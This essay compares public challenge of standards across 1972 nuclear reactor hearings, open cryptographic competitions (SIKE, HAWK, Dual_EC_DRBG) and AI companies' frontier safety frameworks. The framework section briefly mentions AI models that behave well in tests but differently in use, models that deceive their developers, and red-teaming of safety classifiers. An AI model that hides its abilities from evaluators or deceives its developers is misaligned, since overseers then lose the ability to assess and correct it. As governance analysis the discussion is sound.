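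Engineers had designed emergency cooling systems mainly from computer calculations. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real one. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of the water poured out through the same break as the original coolant. The tests showed that the calculations had failed to predict what would happen, but the model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so they did not prove that the real systems would fail.

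The AEC tried to keep the results quiet. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that required the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit in such an accident. But in experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees lower, which could block the flow of water. The AEC stopped funding those experiments the same month.

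That December, the board hearing the case of another reactor, Indian Point 2 in New York, told the AEC it had serious questions about the interim criteria. The AEC had more than 50 applications under review and did not want to repeat this argument for each one, so it moved the issue to a single national hearing, which opened on 27 January 1972. The board for this hearing consisted of AEC employees. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. Ford and a Chicago lawyer, Myron Cherry, did most of the questioning for the citizens' groups, and Henry Kendall, a physicist, did the technical analysis.

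The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel described the hearings soon afterwards in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*. They sympathised with the critics, but much of their account consists of sworn testimony. The interveners could not subpoena anyone, but they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released most of the internal memos they had asked for. In one memo, from June 1971, Morris Rosen, the AEC's specialist on reactor systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, rejected the whole approach behind the criteria. Colmar also called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" when he testified at the hearings.

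Cherry asked whether any member of the AEC's task force could not personally support its official testimony. G. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that cooling systems that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown if one variable in the computer programs was 20 per cent too high. Others testified that an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben. Cherry asked which of the two understood that area better, and Hanauer said Lauben did.

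P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had stopped, had submitted a bland written statement. Under questioning, he said many colleagues shared his doubts about the criteria, and he read out 28 names. J. Curtis Haire, the manager of nuclear safety at the Idaho site, confirmed that AEC headquarters had stopped his laboratory from discussing what its tests meant for real reactors. He believed headquarters wanted to avoid answering questions from the public.

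These people already understood reactors without help from Ford or Kendall. When a Westinghouse lawyer asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more than the two of them, Kendall replied that the experts at Oak Ridge knew plenty, but that nobody heard them. At the hearing, they had to answer under oath, in front of people the AEC did not employ.

It did not protect them afterwards. Haire lost his post and was given another in "program development", though his employers denied it was a reprisal. Rosen had moved to an advisory job just before the hearings. An AEC lawyer accidentally handed Ford a list of hints for witnesses, the tenth of which was "Never disagree with established policy."

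The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, stayed away from the rule-making hearing. In a letter of January 1972, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, the committee said it wanted the public to see its advice only in written consensus reports. INPO's defenders would recognise the wish to deliberate in private, but a consensus report can hide who disagreed. Hanauer admitted under questioning that the three committee members who knew most about emergency cooling had expressed concerns about the criteria.

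Walker, who was the NRC's official historian, notes that cross-examination by industry lawyers also led some of the doubters to acknowledge errors in their own calculations that had made the criteria look worse than they were. Most of the experts with reservations thought the calculations unproven but did not go as far as the interveners, who wanted the AEC to stop licensing reactors of this type.

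### Which rules changed

The AEC's final rule, issued on 28 December 1973, lowered the temperature limit from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees, limited how much of the fuel tubes' metal could oxidise, and specified the assumptions companies had to use in their calculations. Kendall had dismissed the staff's draft as largely "cosmetic", because nobody had yet tested the cooling on a realistic scale. But the manufacturers had mostly wanted weaker criteria than the interim ones, so the stricter rule was a modest success for the interveners.

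Other changes came sooner. Westinghouse redesigned its fuel to run cooler in an accident, and the manufacturers started new experiments. A Westinghouse official told Ford privately that the hearings were having a "good effect" on the company. In May 1973 the AEC took control of safety research away from Milton Shaw, an official who had been unable to answer Ford's questions about his own testimony. Congress split the AEC the following year, separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The hearings added to the case for the split, though the energy crisis had also led the government to reorganise its energy agencies.

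The interveners did not stop any reactors. In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling issue and proceed with licensing 17 plants. Kendall concluded that the agency had used the national hearing to remove a troublesome question from the local ones.

Later evidence supported the reactors more than their critics. Larger tests from the late 1970s onwards showed that emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations assumed, and in 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. Ian Forbes, a nuclear engineer and former member of the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-wrote a sharp criticism of the AEC's handling of emergency cooling in 1971, but by 1974 he had decided that the issue was satisfactorily resolved. The later test results do not show that the AEC was right in 1971, because it did not have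 them then and had just cancelled some of the work that might have produced them.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also followed a sequence that the hearings had hardly examined, because a hearing covers only the faults that somebody thinks to raise. The hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, the leak was small and the emergency cooling started properly, but the operators reduced its flow.

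### Delay

The industry's main complaint about hearings is that they take too long. Utilities said in the 1970s that interveners raised trivial points to hold up a plant, and each month of delay cost the owner of a finished reactor millions of dollars. A group that wants no reactor at all does have an incentive to cause delay, whatever the merits of its argument. Many objections also had nothing to do with accidents. Before the cooling issue surfaced, opponents often fought over warm water discharged into rivers and lakes, and utilities spent millions on cooling towers and ponds in response. The warm water was a real environmental problem, but solving it did not make a meltdown less likely.

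Planning, building and starting a nuclear plant took about seven years in 1967 and ten or eleven by the end of the 1970s. Walker accepts that contested applications lengthened the process, both directly and by tying up the AEC's reviewers. But he also quotes the Congressional Budget Office, which found in 1979 that about 80 per cent of the delay at reactors under construction came from private events or decisions unrelated to the NRC's, such as strikes, shortages of materials and trouble raising money.

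As a rough guide, if the same proportion applied to the three or four years by which construction times had grown, everything the regulator did would account for seven to ten months, and hearings for some part of that. That delay is significant if the objections are worthless, but it seems justified if one of them finds a serious fault in a design that dozens of plants share.

More recently, the NRC has complained about its own procedures. When it announced new hearing rules in March 2026, it said that disputes had historically run well past the 12 to 18 months it now has for a whole licensing decision. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*, the agency expects its proposal to save $51.7 million between 2026 and 2030. That is about $10 million a year nationwide, which is small compared with the price of a single large reactor, but a developer waiting for a licence may care more about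 the time.

### The new hearing rules

The deadlines come from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. The changes also respond to the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024. In November 2025 the NRC (2025) repealed several of its hearing procedures that it considered redundant or inconsistent with the law. It did not invite public comment because it said the changes did not affect outsiders' substantive rights.

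*Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), which the NRC proposed in March, goes further. Most disputes would have to finish within 8 to 14 months. Once a board admitted a contention, the hearing on the evidence would have to begin as soon as practicable, even if NRC staff had not finished reviewing the application. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), called this a meaningful improvement but thought the results would depend on how the NRC carried it out. In September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 20 October as the date for the final rule.

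An early hearing has the advantage that objections are much cheaper to accept while a design is still on paper. By the time anybody questioned the emergency cooling in 1971, companies had already built it into reactors worth billions of dollars, which made it hard for the AEC to conclude that it did not work. But the interveners of 1972 based their case largely on the AEC staff's own doubts. If a hearing takes place before the staff have reached their conclusions, outsiders will have less of that material, and a tight schedule gives them less time to find an expert who can interpret it.

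The NRC is also changing its mandatory hearings, which the law requires for certain licences even if nobody objects. They used to come at the end, when the commission checked whether its staff had reviewed the application properly. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since 15 May, loosened the rules for conducting them. The agency also dropped a requirement for specific environmental findings and now emphasises early public participation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). In June the NRC moved to hold these hearings near the start of a review, as ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reported. Residents may find a hearing at that stage more useful, but it cannot check the staff's review because the staff will not have done it yet.

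Interveners had already lost much of their ability to cross-examine witnesses, which had been one of their most important tools in 1972. Since 2004, board members have asked most of the questions at the majority of NRC hearings, and a party that wants to cross-examine a witness has to persuade the board that it is necessary. A technically trained judge may well ask better questions than a hostile lawyer, but might not have asked Lauben's whole task force, in front of its chairman, which of them disagreed with the official line.

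## Open attack on proposed standards in cryptography

Before cryptographers adopt a new cipher, they usually publish the complete design and invite everyone to break it. A successful break settles the argument, whatever the attacker's qualifications. Outsiders at a reactor hearing, by contrast, can question the experts but cannot test the emergency cooling themselves. Cryptography therefore provides the strongest argument for public challenge, although the field has also had a notorious failure.

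### Why cryptographers publish their designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of everything except the key, a short secret such as a number. Enemies capture machines and bribe clerks, so they eventually learn how a cipher works. An army can change a stolen key in an afternoon, but replacing all its cipher machines takes years.

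If a cipher meets this standard, publishing its design does not help attackers and lets outsiders look for mistakes. This reasoning does not apply to the worst-case gas cloud analyses that the US Congress restricted in 1999. A chemical plant has nothing like a key that it can change after a leak, so an attacker who has seen the analysis will still know where the chlorine is.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, still classifies the designs of some of its own ciphers, and it has enough cryptographers to review them in private. Organisations without such a staff have done worse with secret designs. From the 1990s, the European standards body ETSI kept secret the ciphers for TETRA, a radio system that many police forces use. Researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the designs from a radio and reported in 2023 that one cipher shortened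 its 80-bit key to 32 bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper had to try about four billion keys instead of a trillion trillion. A laptop could do that in about a minute. ETSI decided later that year to publish the ciphers.

### How a competition works

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes cryptographic standards for the US government, and much of the world adopts them. Its predecessor chose a cipher in the 1970s after private consultations with the NSA, and people suspected for years that the NSA had built in a weakness. When NIST needed a replacement in 1997, it announced an open competition. Fifteen teams entered designs and attacked one another's. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

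Since 2016 NIST has used much the same method to replace the public-key cryptography that a large quantum computer could break. Entrants submit a full specification, working code and an analysis of the attacks they know about. They also state how much work an attacker would need, and a critic can refute that claim by finding an attack that needs less. At the lowest permitted security level, the stated work should be at least that of searching through every 128-bit AES key, which NIST puts at about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations.

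NIST posts the entries online. Critics publish their attacks, and designers reply on a public mailing list. Both can also meet at conferences, and NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six between 2018 and 2025. After a year or more, NIST drops some designs, lets the other teams adjust theirs and opens another round. NIST is also running a separate competition for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Nine candidates reached its third round in May 2026 and five dropped out, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026).

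### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three finalists when Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, published an attack on it in February 2022. He could recover a secret key for the version at the lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST left Rainbow out of the designs it selected that July.

A few weeks later, researchers broke SIKE, which two people can use to agree on a secret key over an open line. The method behind it dated from 2011, and NIST had moved it into a fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, a forum user's post, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), alerted NIST's mailing list to a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium. Their program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in 62 minutes on a single processor core. Later improvements cut this to ten minutes.

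In SIKE, each person publishes a few extra points on a curve so that the other can finish the calculation. In *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to turn those points into a test for guesses at the secret key. Their program guesses a small piece of the key, tests it, and moves on to the next piece once a guess passes, which a wrong guess almost never does. If a four-digit combination lock clicked at each correct digit, a thief could similarly open it in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000.

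Castryck and Decru published their program, so others could check the attack for themselves. Two days later, in the talk *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) offered to demonstrate it on a challenge for which Microsoft had promised $50,000, and said it would take less than five minutes. NCC Group, a security company, described how to rewrite the attack for SageMath, which is free software. The Hacker News (2022) reported that David Jao, a co-inventor of SIKE, accepted that the attack "breaks SIKE".

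The flaw in SIKE's design went unfound through eleven years in public, so a design's long survival is weaker evidence of its security than it may seem. The attack still came in time, because SIKE was not yet a standard. When Google and Cloudflare tested it on live traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established method that an attacker would also have had to break.

### HAWK

HAWK was a fast, compact signature scheme from a team that included Léo Ducas of Leiden University. Other researchers had published hints about where it might be weak. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry could halve HAWK's bits of security, but nobody knew of such a symmetry. When NIST advanced HAWK to the third round, it encouraged further analysis of the assumption the scheme depended on.

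Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the missing symmetry. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees.

HAWK's designers provided a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attacks. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis recovered working secret keys for it within a few hours on one server. Their program then signs a message with the recovered key and gives the signature to HAWK's reference code. If that code accepts the signature, the attack has worked, so people can check the result without understanding the mathematics.

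Nobody can run the attack on the full-size versions, so the evidence for those is a calculation. Straznickas and Weis estimate that breaking HAWK-512 takes at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations, compared with the designers' figure of 2¹⁵⁰. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years. But 2¹⁰⁸ is far below NIST's minimum, and a less cautious estimate in the same paper is about 2⁸¹. The designers could have restored the strength by doubling the parameters. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they told NIST this would make HAWK uncompetitive, and withdrew it on 29 July.

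The one-day turnaround understates how long the process took, because Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The designers also had much less to lose than Boeing or a reactor owner, since nobody had deployed HAWK.

It is unclear how long the flaw would have survived without AI. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) mentions a human who reached similar results later that week. That suggests a human could have found the last step, although it is easier to find an attack after hearing that one exists.

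China's competition for new ciphers opened in September 2026, and Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counted 104 public findings in the first three days. An AI-assisted search found programming errors on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second.

### When the attackers are wrong

Critics of proposed standards make mistakes too. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted a different attack on HAWK that would have been so efficient that larger keys would have helped little. It depended on four assumptions they had not yet tested. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, spent two days building the attack with the help of AI models. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), he reports that when he doubled the size of a toy version, a quantity that largely determines how many attempts the attack needs rose from 242 to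 87,330, far faster than the fourth assumption allowed. Within ten days of the paper's appearance, Saarinen had published his objection and Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues had posted a correction.

Another team withdrew its estimates of the computation needed for an attack on a candidate called RYDE about two weeks after announcing the attack. The designers had questioned one of the team's assumptions, and Sauerbier Couvée (2025), in *New hybrid attack on RYDE round 2*, told the mailing list that RYDE's current settings were still secure. Such a false alarm takes up some of specialists' time, which is less disruptive than delaying a finished reactor.

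Checking is much slower when nobody can run the attack. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack needs the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is too many to carry out in practice. The model found it in about a week, according to Anthropic, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

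### The generator that stayed in the standard

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that computers need for making cryptographic keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and had not gone through a competition.

The standard fixes two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator derives a number r from its secret internal state and multiplies both points by it. It releases most of the result rQ as its random output and uses rP to make its next state. Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can multiply rQ by d to get rP, because d × rQ = r × dQ = rP. They can then predict everything the generator will produce, including future keys. The output omits 16 bits, so they first have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

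Working out d from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked Q and d first and calculated P from them. The standard did not show how the NSA had chosen P and Q.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained all this in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of planting a backdoor. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised the problem that November and advised people not to use the generator. NIST kept the generator in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken cryptographic standards. Within days NIST recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2015 it finished removing the generator from the standard.

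The evidence was public in 2007, and competent people had understood and reported it. The process failed because NIST did not have to answer them, and nobody could force it to act by demonstrating a backdoor in the standard. Shumow and Ferguson could show how a backdoor would work, but only someone who already knew the secret number d could prove that the official points had one. In a competition, the suspicion of a backdoor would probably have been enough to eliminate the design, because NIST would have had rivals to choose from. Once Dual_EC_DRBG was a standard, the critics had to prove that the backdoor existed. NIST also relied on the NSA for expertise, and in 2014 outside reviewers told it to hire more cryptographers of its own.

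Many experts had also lost interest because the generator was so slow that they assumed nobody would use it, but some companies did. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA, a security company, had made it the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Juniper Networks used a version with its own Q in its firewalls, and in 2015 it discovered that intruders had tampered with the software. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new Q decrypt customers' traffic.

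### The unexplained seeds

Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, cites Dual_EC_DRBG as one reason cryptographers distrusted other numbers from the NSA, including the seeds of the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000. Those curves protect much of the web. A seed is an arbitrary number that a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns into one of the values that define the curve.

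The hash prevents anyone from working backwards from a chosen curve to a seed. But an agency that secretly knew how to break a few curves could try huge numbers of seeds until one produced such a curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) studies how much computation this sabotage would take.

The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas could not reconstruct the phrase and died in 2023. That year, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for finding it.

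In October 2026 a team at Anthropic claimed the bounty. Valsorda (2026) confirmed the answer with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator that the NSA's engineers had started from the computer's clock. For the most widely used curve, P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997, and the program tried 1,842 candidates before it reached the published seed.

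Even if the NSA had picked the most convenient second in 1997 or 1998, it would have had only about a billion options. The sabotage critics described needed about a trillion times as many. Nobody knows why the agency skipped roughly half the seeds that seem to have been valid.

Most specialists had trusted the curves, since a backdoor would have required a weakness that everyone else had missed for decades. Valsorda still thought the speculation had harmed confidence in systems that were sound. In March 2026 the blockchain company Chia (2026) was still discussing the opacity of P-256 and pointing readers to arguments for other curves. If the NSA's engineers had written down the method and the times in 1997, anyone could have checked the seeds by running a short program.

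### Open code that nobody read

Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, is the standard counterexample to the claim, often made by advocates of open-source software, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". OpenSSL is a free program that encrypted a large share of the world's web traffic, and anybody could read its code.

OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the actual message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret key. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently, and the public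 learned of it in April 2014, when about half a million websites were vulnerable.

The Heartbleed flaw had been visible in OpenSSL's public code for two years, and testing for it took seconds. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, even though some of the richest companies in the world depended on it. Each company could assume that somebody else had read the code. After the flaw was disclosed, technology companies pledged several million dollars to maintain OpenSSL and similar projects.

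NIST's competitions avoid this problem by limiting the number of designs and giving people a reason to attack them. AI may also make reading code much less work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has found errors in several major cryptographic libraries. Someone still has to confirm and repair each error.

### What other technologies could copy

A cipher's specification and code are the complete cipher, so a student who downloads them can attack the same mathematics that a bank will use. Physical products differ from their drawings, so publishing the design of the Titan submersible would have exposed the choice of carbon fibre but not the crack in the first hull. The software that brought down the Boeing 737 MAX was closer to a cipher. If Boeing had published the final version, a pilots' union could have fed it a false sensor reading in a simulator and timed how long crews took to respond.

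Decisive tests are harder for other fields to copy. A second team in Gujarat could repeat a wastewater reading, but the AEC's critics in 1972 would have needed a large test reactor to settle whether the emergency cooling worked. Evaluations of AI models are even less decisive, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. Where no test is decisive, an objection can stay unresolved for years, as the objection to Dual_EC_DRBG did.

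Cryptographers also reward people for finding faults. A successful attack can make a young researcher's career, and CRYPTO, one of the field's main conferences, gave its 2026 best-paper award to an attack. Cash prizes help but can end too soon. Until May 2024, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered money for breaking small versions of the McEliece encryption scheme. In 2026 Saarinen solved five of the institute's unsolved challenges, three of them in minutes on a laptop, and calculated that they would have earned him $50,000 two years earlier. By contrast, OceanGate sued David Lochridge after he reported Titan's faults.

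A regulator could set up rewards of this kind and hold its review before companies have invested heavily. NIST can reject a candidate with little disruption because no one depends on the candidate yet. The AEC did not have this advantage with emergency cooling.

Openness is riskier when the flaw is in a cipher that people already use, because publishing the attack also helps criminals. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reported in December that the two companies' researchers had found the weaknesses behind a warning from the NSA. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. The usual compromise is to first tell the people who can repair the flaw and publish later. This works well for software that updates overnight, but much less well for a cipher in millions of bank cards.

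The strongest attacks may soon come from AI models that a few companies control. Those companies would then decide which ciphers to examine and whom to tell first about the results. Anthropic shared advance copies of its July results with the US government and industry partners. Saarinen wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography so that independent researchers can keep doing this work.

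## AI companies' safety frameworks and the 2026 White House accord

The companies whose AI models found flaws in ciphers also have to judge how dangerous those models are. They use risk protocols that they write themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

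### How a framework works

A framework usually starts from a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to disaster. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this could happen. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each danger. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for automated machine-learning research and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

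Next the company tests whether the model has reached a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. In seven of the twelve frameworks, the company promised to draw out the model's full abilities, because a test that misses some of them makes a model look safer than it is.

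A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others, such as classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests), limit what users can do with it. OpenAI has committed not to release a "High" model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. Eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development.

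The company makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), specialists draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in choosing directors, learn of the decision afterwards. It needs their approval only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Unlike the Boeing delegates who worried about MCAS, Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation.

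### A company marking its own work

AI companies have mostly set themselves vaguer standards than the numerical ones in NIST's cipher competitions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve companies below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and found thresholds that depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". An outsider can hardly prove that a company has not "sufficiently" reduced a risk if the company alone decides when it has.

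Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of capability would require. It found the lists too rigid and now expects a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe. This approach is reasonable while nobody knows which controls will work. But Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every frontier company's arguments.

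The companies also do most of the measuring. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from its bounties, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The result may well be right, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

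Interpreting a result can be harder than measuring it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects the rate of progress to double, and if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. If developers used three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms became three times as efficient, the combined gain would be ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

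*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two conclusions about this threshold that Anthropic published within two days in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

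The difference could still matter, because Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic could argue that it has crossed the threshold but none of its models has. Outsiders have already disagreed with Anthropic about a related judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

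### The promise to pause

A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The promise applied whatever its rivals did, although Anthropic had always warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

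On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise. Its framework now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even users backed by powerful states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and publish reports that an outsider has reviewed.

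Anthropic's reason was that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Two months before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues criticised companies for measuring their risks against those of competitors, because standards across the industry could then weaken together. This objection applies to Anthropic's argument too. A pause by one company might achieve little, but every company can make that argument, and none will pause if they all do.

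Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. The second condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic had five such competitors, and each had an independent four-in-five chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Neither promise covers a close race against companies whose safety is hard to judge, which is when a company is most tempted to hurry. In such cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

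The same rewrite introduced the risk reports and their outside reviews. Anthropic (2026) announced the changes as a way to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Anthropic has therefore promised to explain more, but it has promised less about what it will do. It revised the framework four more times by July and still listed the July version as current on 2 December. One of the July changes reduced the audience for complete, unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

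Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also publishes the old versions with the differences marked, which at least lets outsiders see when it has weakened a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

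### Twelve frameworks, graded

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

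The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median company scored 20 per cent, while the best existing practices combined would have earned 75. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff who were not involved in the work check whether the company followed its own procedures. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, and only three other companies mentioned a similar role. Governance should be among the easier things to improve, because an AI company can copy a bank's audit department, whereas nobody has a proven method for controlling a model that deceives its developers.

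The study graded companies on their documents, but a company might do more or less than it promises. The study also checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. OceanGate's long safety manual might have scored well under such a system. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

The scope of an outside audit also matters more than having one. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its framework. Under the framework, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that every risk report came out on time without considering whether the models were safe. The chemical industry's auditors took a similar approach after 2005, with no measurable effect.

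Anthropic has since added a better kind of review, in which outsiders examine its risk reports. They must address the quality of the reasoning, any disagreement with the main claims, and whether the redactions are justified. The trust must approve the reviewer and, since April 2026, can request a review even when the framework does not require one.

### Evidence of restraint

Companies have some good arguments for keeping these decisions. Their staff know the models best, a point President Trump made when he told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex systems. Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic changed its biological weapons threshold in May 2026, three months after its previous major revision, while the EPA has repeatedly changed its position over almost a decade on what chemical plants must tell their neighbours. A company can also drop an inconvenient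 rule quickly, but a regulator that takes years to write a rule may end up with one that describes obsolete models.

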